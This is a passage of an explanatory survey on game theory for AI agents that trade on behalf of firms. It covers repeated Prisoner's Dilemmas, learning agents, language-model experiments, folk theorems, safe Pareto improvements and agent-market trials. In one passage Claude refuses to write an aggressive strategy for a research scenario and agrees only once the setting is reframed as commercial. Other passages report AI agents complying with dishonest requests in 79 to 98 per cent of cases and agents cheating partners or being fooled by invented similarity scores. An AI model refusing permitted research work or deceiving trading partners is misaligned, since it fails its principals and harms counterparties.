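When Boczoń and colleagues changed the group size from four to two, or from two to four, halfway through a session, cooperation gradually moved towards the usual level for the new size, regardless of people's past success or failure.

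### What communication changes

Agents have no incentive to keep promises in a single deal. When they deal repeatedly and δ is above the cooperation threshold, an agent that expects its partner to keep a promise does better to keep its own. A message can then help by making each agent more confident that the other will cooperate. At δ = 0.6, that confidence must be above one half.

The promise still doesn't prove that an agent will cooperate, because an agent that intends to cheat would also like its partner to believe it. At δ = 0.9, being believed raises the total for the cheater's principal from 10 to 14. But if the agent expects its partner to trust the promise and play grim trigger, it could earn 30 by keeping its word. Whether talk leads to cooperation therefore depends on whether each agent believes the other has been persuaded.

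Exchanging messages before a game can greatly increase cooperation between people. Boczoń and colleagues studied a game in which, without messages, fewer than 1 per cent of moves after the first round were cooperative. When players could exchange free-form messages beforehand, cooperation reached 95 per cent in the first round and 80 per cent afterwards. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the discount rate so that cooperation was at best barely an equilibrium. This suggests that the messages worked by reducing doubt, not simply by making people kinder to each other.

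The form of the message seems to matter too. Earlier experiments that Boczoń and colleagues review usually found small, temporary gains from limited, structured messages and large, lasting ones from free conversation. So the buyer's and supplier's agents might need to discuss what counts as a bad shipment and how they would respond to one, not just signal "cooperate".

### Where learning agents end up

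Software agents can also learn by trial and error which strategy works best. Boczoń and colleagues ran learning algorithms of a kind that companies use to set prices, and found that the algorithms' long-run behaviour matched that of the people in the experiments. But the outcome can depend on how an agent learns.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents that estimate the long-run value of each move. They usually choose the move with the higher estimate, but occasionally choose at random to keep exploring. Each agent remembers only whether both sides cooperated in the last round, which leaves four possible strategies. These include always defecting and a short-memory form of grim trigger, which cooperates only if both sides did so in the last round. Two agents playing this form of grim trigger can return to cooperation by accident through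 their random moves.

Exploration slightly raises the minimum δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and agents that choose at random a tenth of the time, their formula gives a minimum of about 0.56. Always defect is also an equilibrium. For some payoffs, though not these, there is also an upper limit on δ, above which only always defect remains an equilibrium.

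Suppose grim trigger and always defect are both equilibria, and each agent revises its strategy by switching straight to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Martucci and colleagues prove that a quarter of random starting points then lead to grim trigger and three quarters to always defect. This is because grim trigger is the best reply only to itself, while always defect is the best reply to the other three strategies, including itself. The share leading to grim trigger stays at a quarter however far δ is above the threshold.

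The shares change if the agents revise their estimates gradually, as programmers often have them do to make learning more stable. Suppose the supplier's agent starts with always defect and the buyer's agent starts with grim trigger. Each learns that it would gain by switching to the other's strategy, so whichever switches first determines which strategy both end up playing. If the agents instead switch straight to best replies, each outcome is equally likely.

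When learning is very gradual, the agent with more to gain from switching usually switches first. If there is also almost no exploration, the amounts the two agents stand to gain are the gain and loss calculated earlier. At δ = 0.6 these are equal, and half the starting points with this mismatched pair lead to grim trigger. At δ = 0.9 they are 16 and 1, and the share given by the formula is about 97 per cent. Here risk dominance describes which of two learning agents is likely to switch first, and neither agent holds any belief about the other.

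Martucci and colleagues prove that between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting points lead to grim trigger, whatever the speed of learning. Gradual learning can favour either equilibrium, depending on the payoffs, δ and the amount of exploration. In one simulated case, it raised the share that reached grim trigger by nearly 150 per cent from a baseline of a quarter.

These results come from a simple game with two remembered situations, and the simulations gave the agents exact values rather than noisy estimates from experience. They still show that two pairs of firms with the same payoffs and the same δ could get different results because an engineer chose a different learning rate.

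### Agents that know they are alike

An agent may also cooperate because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice, even if defection would go unpunished. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this with nine language models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its counterpart, from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked for ten decisions at each level of similarity.

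Without the similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and kept cooperating at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most when the score was 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

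In their written reasoning, the models regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, which suggests self-interest more than goodwill. Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal condition. Let b be the chance that the counterpart switches whenever the agent does. If both are cooperating, an agent that considers defecting expects T with probability 1 − b and P with probability b. Cooperation is stable if:

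R ≥ (1 − b)T + bP, or b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the condition for grim trigger with b in place of δ, so the threshold in the example is again 0.5. Under grim trigger, an agent that cheats loses later because its partner responds, whereas here it expects to lose immediately, even if there is no second deal, because its partner is probably cheating too.

Strong similarity can also remove mutual defection as an equilibrium, which repetition never does. In the example, if both agents are defecting, an agent that considers cooperating expects a payoff of 3b instead of 1, so it prefers to switch once b is above 1/3.

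Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what its choice causes. Since the counterpart decides separately, causal decision theory recommends defection however similar the two agents are. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. The supplier's agent therefore can't assume that a similar counterpart will draw the same conclusion from their similarity.

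The models were also poor at judging whether the score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the researchers told them the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally identified these scores as noise, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25 per cent of trials and Gemma in about 67 per cent. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by inventing a high score and then delivering lower quality.

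Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents running the same model are exact copies only if they also have the same instructions and surrounding software, whereas a manufacturer and a retailer will usually instruct their agents differently. But in repeated dealings, even modest similarity could be useful evidence about whether the other agent will play grim trigger. At δ = 0.8, cooperating pays if an agent puts the chance of that above one in seven.

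## Which cooperative arrangement, and whom it favours

So far, the two agents have cooperated in only one way, by exchanging full quality for full payment. Patient agents can sustain many other arrangements, some of which heavily favour one principal. For instance, the supplier's agent might deliver reduced quality every third month while the buyer's agent keeps paying in full. The supplier would then average 3.67 points per deal and the buyer 2. That is less than the 3 points the buyer would get from full cooperation, but twice what it gets from mutual defection, so its agent may do better to accept the lower quality.

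### The range of possible payoffs

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they knew of it long before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that some mix of outcomes could produce can be the result of an equilibrium in the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. Rasmusen (1992) points out that theorists state the result differently depending on what they count as an outcome or an equilibrium and how they add up payoffs over an endless game.

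In the example, an agent can guarantee its principal 1 point per deal by always defecting. Suppose the buyer's agent always cooperates and the supplier's agent defects in a fraction f of the deals. The average payoffs are:

Supplier: 3(1 − f) + 5f = 3 + 2f

Buyer: 3(1 − f) + 0f = 3 − 3f

The buyer gets more than 1 as long as f is below 2/3. The supplier's agent can therefore defect in nearly two thirds of deals, which raises the supplier's average payoff from 3 to almost 4.33 and lowers the buyer's from 3 to just over 1. These payoffs are reversed if the buyer's agent is the one that defects. Each one-sided defection gives the defecting agent's firm 2 more points than mutual cooperation would and the other firm 3 fewer, so the most lopsided arrangements also have the smallest combined payoffs.

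The theorem also covers results that are poor for both sides. Two agents that both cooperate in one deal out of four and both defect in the rest earn their principals 1.5 points each, and this can be an equilibrium.

A lower δ rules out the more lopsided arrangements. Suppose both agents answer any departure from the agreed schedule with permanent defection. The buyer's agent is most tempted to cheat when it expects a good shipment this month and a bad one next month. It can take 5 points now instead of 3, and the future it gives up starts with a zero. If the supplier's agent reduces quality every second month, the buyer's agent keeps to the schedule only if:

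3/(1 − δ²) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0

This requires a δ of at least 0.84. The table gives the lowest δ for several schedules, with the bad months spread as evenly as possible and the averages taken over a full cycle.

| Supplier's agent reduces quality | Supplier's average | Buyer's average | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Every third month | 3.67 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Every second month | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
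| Three months in five | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

If δ is below 2/3, the buyer's agent would cheat in the month before a scheduled bad shipment, even if there were only one. The supplier could still schedule a bad shipment for the first month, because the buyer's agent would have no earlier month in which to cheat.

Unequal arrangements can be more stable when one side moves first. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019) studies a leader that sees the follower's move before making its own. The leader promises to answer defection with defection, and to return cooperation only some of the time. With the payoffs used here, a leader that returned cooperation half the time would average 4 points and the follower 1.5. The follower can't defect without the leader seeing it first, so it has nothing to gain by defecting. If the leader breaks its promise,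 the follower can punish it at a loss of only 0.5 points per deal, while the leader loses 3. This makes the leader more likely to keep to the unequal terms, so the follower may accept them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the buyer and supplier, whose agents act before they see each other's moves.

### When a fair demand looks like cheating

The principals want different points in this range, and their agents may act on different ideas of what is fair. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the supplier's agent thinks it may reduce quality every third month because its principal has absorbed a rise in material costs. The buyer's agent expects full quality every month and plays grim trigger. In month three, the supplier's agent sends a lower-quality shipment, which it considers permitted. The buyer's agent treats this as cheating and invents deductions from month four onward. The supplier's agent sees those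 deductions as the first breach and retaliates. Each principal then gets 1 point per deal, although either arrangement would have given each of them at least 2.

Refusing a bad arrangement can still be sensible, because the other side may give way. Game theorists often illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and crash if neither does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use it to explain why folk theorems don't tell players which outcome to agree on. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. Each also has reason to claim to expect this, whether or not they do.

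The conflict is harder to resolve when the possible deals are unequal in size. Suppose the two firms can trade in large orders, worth 4 points to the supplier and 1 to the buyer, or in small orders, worth 2 to each. If their agents insist on different sizes, no order is placed and both firms get nothing. The supplier's agent aims for the largest total gain, which favours large orders, while the buyer's agent aims for equal gains, which favours small ones. A third rule, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two gains and favours an even mix of large and small orders.

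| Rule | Orders | Supplier | Buyer | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Always large | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Equal gains | Always small | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Largest product | Half large, half small | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

These payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). All three rules are impartial, in that they would give the same answer if the firms swapped places. Impartiality still excludes some demands. For example, no impartial rule would favour payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10), because (1, 11) has a smaller total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off side.

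Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when learning agents pursue different measures of joint welfare. One of their algorithms learns to cooperate in a way that maximises a chosen measure, and to punish partners that defect. The researchers trained some agents to maximise total payoff and others to limit inequality, then paired agents that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs typically cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, pairs that shared a measure did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different measures did much worse.

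In one of these games, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They earn the largest total by always collecting a shared coin together, but one of them benefits more from it. A rule that limits inequality sometimes lets the other agent take a coin of its own. Agents using the algorithm classed some of their partner's moves as defection and punished the partner for them, even though the partner was following an impartial rule. In the game with large and small orders, the agents didn't punish each other, but they also had no way to respond to the disagreement.

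### Ways of settling on one arrangement

Sometimes one arrangement stands out to both sides without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an arrangement a focal point. In the running example, the two firms have identical payoffs, so equal treatment is an obvious choice. The choice between large and small orders has no such symmetry.

Precedent can help the agents settle on an arrangement. If the firms' human staff always traded in small orders, each agent can expect the other to continue doing so, whatever either thinks of the terms. But both agents need the same record of past dealings, and a lopsided precedent will keep favouring the same firm.

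The firms could also alternate between large and small orders. This gives the same averages as the even mix in the table, and neither agent has to give up its preferred size permanently. But each must accept its less preferred size half the time and trust the other to do the same.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 coordinated poorly in a ten-round game where two players scored only if they chose the same option. One option gave the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other gave them 7 and 10. People often learn to alternate in such games, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, so the two matched only half the time. It scored about 50 points, when alternating would have earned it 85.

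When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five onwards as a player and from round three as an observer of the same game. But it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. When they told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round five.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. Defection is the equilibrium strategy when both sides know the game will last ten rounds, so this isn't a mistake in itself. But GPT-4 also behaved the same way in the last round as in earlier ones, and didn't respond to changes in the chance that the game would continue, which suggests that it wasn't reasoning about how long the game would last. It did start cooperating again when it was told that other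 players sometimes make mistakes. An agent this unforgiving would end any arrangement that allowed its partner an occasional defection, unless its principal had told it that such defections were allowed.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own, people matched its choice more often in the coordination game and scored more points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and people's scores didn't change. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and some later models reason step by step by default, so a firm's current agent may not have the same weakness. The firm can check by testing the agent against a partner that alternates.

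A side payment would settle the dispute over order sizes more directly. If the firms always trade in large orders and the supplier pays the buyer 1.5 points each time, both get 2.5. This satisfies both the agent that wants the largest total and the one that wants equal gains, as long as a point is worth the same to both firms and the agents have authority to make the payments.

The agents could negotiate the arrangement before the first deal, but each can still hold out for its preferred terms. The ability to make binding commitments may even make this problem worse. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

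Stastny and colleagues instead gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. If an agent detects that its partner is following a different rule from its own, it picks again from its set, and it punishes only moves that it can't explain in this way. With this change, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

However, a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. In the example, suppose that two flexible agents end up with each order size equally often and that no orders are lost while they search for a match. The table gives the supplier's payoff first.

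| | Buyer's agent accepts either size | Buyer's agent insists on small orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent accepts either size** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Supplier's agent insists on large orders** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does best with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. The two principals are therefore playing Chicken when they decide how to instruct their agents.

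### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for joint instructions that achieve this however the agents then play. The principals don't have to agree on what is fair, or even predict which equilibrium their agents will reach.

In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. By default, each country's representative either sends an army to claim the desert or yields it, and if both send armies there is a war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to choose only between sending an unarmed leader and yielding, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but there is no war if both claim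 the desert.

The buyer and the supplier could similarly tell their agents to bargain over order sizes as before, and to treat disagreement as worth nothing. If the agents disagreed, the firms would exchange a small trial order worth 1 point to each.

| Result of the bargaining | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the joint instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents choose large orders | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
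| Both agents choose small orders | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| The agents disagree | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this kind of replacement renegotiation.

Each firm must make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise the buyer could tell its agent to hold out for small orders while the supplier's agent went on bargaining as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can be an equilibrium if each side can see the other's instructions and the agents must follow them. A retailer that keeps its agent's prompt secret can't show the supplier that its instruction is conditional.

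The method also assumes that agents never choose a move if another would leave them better off whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption can fail when agents play repeatedly, because they may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The method therefore suits a one-off negotiation over the terms of trade better than the monthly deals that follow.

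A safe improvement also can't reduce one side's good result to help the other. Suppose two agents are equally likely to reach payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4), so each principal expects 2 points, and a third outcome would give both 3. Always choosing the third outcome would be better for both on average, but it isn't safe, because a principal that would have received 4 loses a point.

Payments can remove this obstacle. The firms could take 3 points each, and the one that would otherwise have received nothing could pay the other 1.5. Both would gain, ending up with 1.5 and 4.5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more frequent and larger. If the firms can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on how the agents play, safe improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely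 opposed.

The principals may prefer different safe improvements, which would leave them with a milder version of the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept whichever one the other side proposes, since it will usually still gain. They also prove that finding a safe improvement is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every large game, although it becomes easy if the agents can coordinate on a replacement for each outcome.

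A principal may also refuse because it expects the other side to bargain harder once disagreement is less harmful. In the example, the buyer gets 1 point from a large order and now also gets 1 point from disagreement, so it loses nothing by making its agent more stubborn. DiGiovanni discusses a possible remedy, in which each side joins only if its joining doesn't change what the other demands. The agents would need some way to verify this. They would also have to understand the scheme, and DiGiovanni reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with substantial background material.

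## What changes when an agent plays for a principal

An instance of an AI agent may stop running long before its principal's dealings end, so how much weight it gives later deals depends on the goals its principal sets.

Suppose the manufacturer starts a new instance of its agent for every session with the retailer, and each session covers five deals. The manufacturer could give every instance the same policy, such as delivering full quality unless the retailer has cheated. An instance can follow that policy even if it gives no weight to what happens after it stops. If the retailer's agent attributes every shipment to the manufacturer, whichever instance sent it, then it can punish the manufacturer in the next session for cheating in this one. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to give its instances a policy that cooperates even in the last deal of a session.

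### Ten sessions of five deals

This example covers ten such sessions, or 50 deals, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The retailer's agent plays grim trigger. To keep the sums simple, we ignore interest and assume both firms expect to keep trading after the tenth session, so neither is planning for a last deal.

If the manufacturer tells its agent to earn as much as possible over the whole relationship, every instance delivers full quality and the manufacturer earns 150 points.

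If the manufacturer tells its agent to earn as much as possible in the current session, the first instance delivers full quality four times and then cheats in the fifth deal, because nothing after that deal counts. It earns 17 points instead of 15. The retailer's agent defects from then on, so each of the other nine instances can earn only 5 points, and the manufacturer's total is 62. In effect, the instruction sets δ to zero at the end of every session, although the manufacturer cares about the next one.

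This changes if the retailer's agent treats each session as a fresh start.

| Manufacturer's instruction | Retailer's agent holds the manufacturer responsible for earlier sessions | Retailer's agent starts afresh each session |
|---|---|---|
| Earn the most over the whole relationship | 150 | 170 |
| Earn the most in this session | 62 | 170 |

In the right-hand column, the manufacturer faces no later penalty for cheating in every fifth deal, so even an agent with a long horizon does it. The retailer gets 120 points instead of 150. A long horizon therefore restrains an agent only if the other side can tell whose conduct it is seeing. A retailer that noticed the pattern would also stop paying in full in those deals, and both firms would then do worse than with steady cooperation.

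### An agent that retaliates when its principal would forgive

Delegation can also make a threat believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling discussed how a bargainer can gain by handing the decision to someone with different incentives or less freedom to give way.

The retailer benefits from an agent that will reliably retaliate. Retaliating under tit-for-tat can earn the retailer less than overlooking a bad shipment. But if the supplier's agent knows that the retailer will overlook bad shipments, it can reduce quality every month, and the retailer gets nothing.

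Now suppose the retailer appoints an agent with a standing order to copy the supplier's last move. At δ = 0.9 the order deters cheating, so the supplier's agent delivers full quality and the retailer never has to carry out the punishment it would have preferred to avoid.

### Instructions the other side can see

Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that principals can use agents to reach cooperative outcomes even in a game played only once, if each side can see the other's contract with its agent. The contract gives the agent different incentives from its principal's, and the other agent can take those incentives into account before it moves.

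A simple version works in the running example. Each firm publishes a rule for scoring its agent. The agent gets 10 if the deal earns its firm exactly 3 points, and otherwise it gets whatever the firm earned. The agents now face these scores:

| | Buyer's agent pays in full | Buyer's agent invents deductions |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent delivers full quality** | 10, 10 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier's agent delivers reduced quality** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

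An agent that expects cooperation now does better by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between the agents even if they deal only once. The retailer would not gain by going back to scoring its agent on profit alone. Its agent would then invent deductions whatever the supplier's agent did. The supplier's agent would see the new rule and deliver reduced quality, and the retailer would earn 1 instead of 3. Both firms therefore have reason to keep the rule, as long as they expect their agents to cooperate under it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so each agent needs to be confident that the other will cooperate, as in repeated play.

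Hidden instructions commit a principal much less. The retailer could announce the scoring rule above and privately tell its agent to maximise profit. If the supplier believed the announcement, the retailer would get 5. But the supplier has no reason to believe it, so both firms end up back at 1.

Michael Katz showed in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that if principals can freely set their agents' incentives and nobody else sees those incentives, delegation leads to the same equilibrium outcomes as playing without agents. He also found exceptions where a contract has to deal with some other problem, such as an agent's dislike of risk. The other side can then infer that the agent's incentives differ from the principal's, even without reading the contract.

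A firm that deploys an AI agent is usually closer to Katz's case. It can show a partner its prompt, but this doesn't prove that the agent is using it, or that the firm won't replace it a minute later. Repeated dealing helps somewhat, because the partner can check the agent's conduct against the announced policy. But this takes time, and an agent that plans to cheat on one large order can behave perfectly until that order arrives.

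### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies the extreme case of visible instructions, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's text as input before choosing a move. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

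If both players submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, they cooperate and earn 3 each. A player that submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved a general result similar to the folk theorem, in which the ability to read the other program replaces the patience required in repeated play.

The identity test is fragile because two programs that behave the same way will defect on each other if one of them contains an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

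A player that always defects against this program gets T with probability ε and P the rest of the time. Cooperating is at least as good if:

R ≥ εT + (1 − ε)P, or 1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right side is the cooperation threshold again, with 1 − ε in place of δ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program deters defection as long as ε is at most one half.

Language-model agents fit this theory poorly. An agent's moves depend not just on its prompt but also on the model's weights, its tools, its stored records and some randomness in how it generates text. A partner that had access to all of this might still be unable to predict the next shipment. The theory applies better if the firm has a model write a short program in advance and then lets that program make the moves.

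### When the principal can step in

All these commitments assume that the principal will not override its agent. But a retailer's managers can usually do so, and the supplier's agent may expect them to.

Let q be the chance that the retailer cancels a retaliation and goes back to full payment. Under tit-for-tat, a supplier that cheats loses 3 points next month if the retailer retaliates. At δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 points today if retaliation is certain, and 2.7(1 − q) if it isn't. It outweighs the 2 points gained by cheating only if q is below about 0.26. Grim trigger's punishment is a loss of 18 points, so it still deters cheating with q as high as about 0.89. A principal that is likely to intervene therefore needs a harsher threat than one that isn't.

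The possibility of an override also weakens an agent's promises. Suppose δ is 0.6, so the buyer's agent should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of facing grim trigger is at least one half. Even if the supplier's agent sincerely intends to deliver full quality, the buyer's agent should defect if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the manufacturer's managers will order a cheap batch anyway.

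A principal's control over human agents is also limited because they may refuse to cheat. Language models may refuse less often. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites an experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with requests for dishonesty in 79 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for human agents.

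But removing the override altogether would be dangerous, because a manager who looks at the evidence may save the relationship after a false alarm. One compromise would be to let managers cancel a punishment only when an inspection that both firms accept shows the supplier didn't cheat. This keeps the threat of punishment for actual cheating.

### When an agent fails its own principal

Two agents may also do badly for their principals for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of problem in games where each principal has an agent that plays on its behalf against other principals' agents. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't act in line with its own principal's preferences, and a cooperation problem arises when the agents don't work well together.

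Either problem can come from poor alignment, meaning that the players' preferences differ, or from poor capabilities, meaning that the players are bad at satisfying their preferences. If the manufacturer scores its agent on the number of orders it closes, the agent may give away discounts, which is a failure of alignment. An agent that has the right goal but misreads a contract fails in capability. If both agents serve their firms faithfully in a single deal, both will defect, and each firm will get 1 point despite perfect control on both sides. Sourbut and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, how alignment and capabilities affect the principals' welfare and how to estimate them from limited observations.

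The agent that maximised each session's result did exactly what it was told and lost the manufacturer 88 points, because the instruction was poorly aligned with the manufacturer's real interest. But closer alignment isn't always better for the principal. The published scoring rule made each agent prefer an outcome of exactly 3 points to one of 5, which no firm does, and both firms gained from the rule.

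Trials of agent-run markets have so far mostly tested how well agents serve their own side. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with agents for both customers and businesses, users' losses came from agents' mistakes rather than from misaligned incentives. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate the prices of real consumer products to study what could go wrong when people authorize agents to transact.

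Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) went further by using real owners and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a budget of $100 and an agent based on a short interview about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded for a week without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

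The researchers also ran three more versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

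The owners barely noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal that can't tell its agent is weak has little reason to replace it.

The owners' instructions mattered less than which model their agents used. Owners who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't sell more, and they didn't get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. One owner asked for the opposite, to protect relationships that would continue after the market ended. He explained that the other traders were coworkers and that he wanted them to think of him as nice.

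The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), used agents to trade books on behalf of employees in six offices after a five-minute chat. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. In reruns with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

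Neither trial provides much evidence about sustained cooperation, because an agent in either market had little opportunity to reward or punish a partner in a later deal. Anthropic doesn't report whether the same two owners' agents dealt with each other repeatedly in *Project Deal*, and most of the goods were one-off household items. *Project Swap* was designed to find each person one book to take home.

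Simulations come closer to the monthly trade in the example. *Diagon* (2026) describes a market in which agents buy and sell work over many rounds and build trading histories with each other. The researchers can make the agents honest, adversarial or collaborative. In one condition, they remove three agents every three rounds to test whether the market still produces good work when its members can't expect to stay long. But no outside owner gains or loses from these deals, so the design leaves out the principal's interests.

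### Choosing an agent is a game too

Each principal has to decide what kind of agent to send before the first deal, and the best choice may depend on what the other principal sends. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using agents whose whole strategy a user can inspect beforehand. They asked two 2024 models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

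For each model, attitude and prompt style, the researchers collected 25 strategies in plain language. In the second prompt style, the model criticised its own strategy and then rewrote it. ChatGPT-4o turned the strategies into Python programs, which the researchers checked for safety before playing them against each other in 1,000-round matches. The table gives the average points per round for a principal whose agent ChatGPT-4o wrote.

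| Prompt | Own agent | Against an aggressive agent | Against a cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Plain | Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| With self-criticism | Aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| With self-criticism | Cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |

Under the plain prompt, each principal does best by matching the other's choice, much as with grim trigger and always defect. A cooperative agent earns 0.91 points more per round than an aggressive one against a cooperative partner, and 0.26 less against an aggressive partner, so it is the better choice if the principal thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is at least about 22 per cent. With self-criticism, the cooperative agent does better against both kinds of partner, and Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) conclude in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* that users would have no incentive to choose aggression.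 They warn, however, that under the plain prompt aggression could sustain itself once it was common.

The researchers also let more successful attitudes spread through groups of 12 agents, starting with eight aggressive ones. With ChatGPT-4o's plain strategies, aggression took over the whole group in about two thirds of runs, no more than its starting share of the group. With Claude's, it took over in 36 per cent.

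When the researchers gave every move a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite, two cooperative agents written by Claude under the plain prompt earned about 2.07 points per round each, down from 2.99. ChatGPT-4o's equivalents earned 2.62. A manufacturer could find such a weakness before dealing with real customers by running its program against a few standard opponents with random errors.

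The model may also refuse the role its principal wants. Claude often declined to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic researchers sharing their findings, and became willing only when the experimenters changed the setting to commercial engineering.

Most firms will instead let a language model choose each move as it goes, and the choice of model then greatly affects how often the agent cooperates. Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, giving them no instructions from a principal. His cooperation rates combine ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and several about shared resources. They range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

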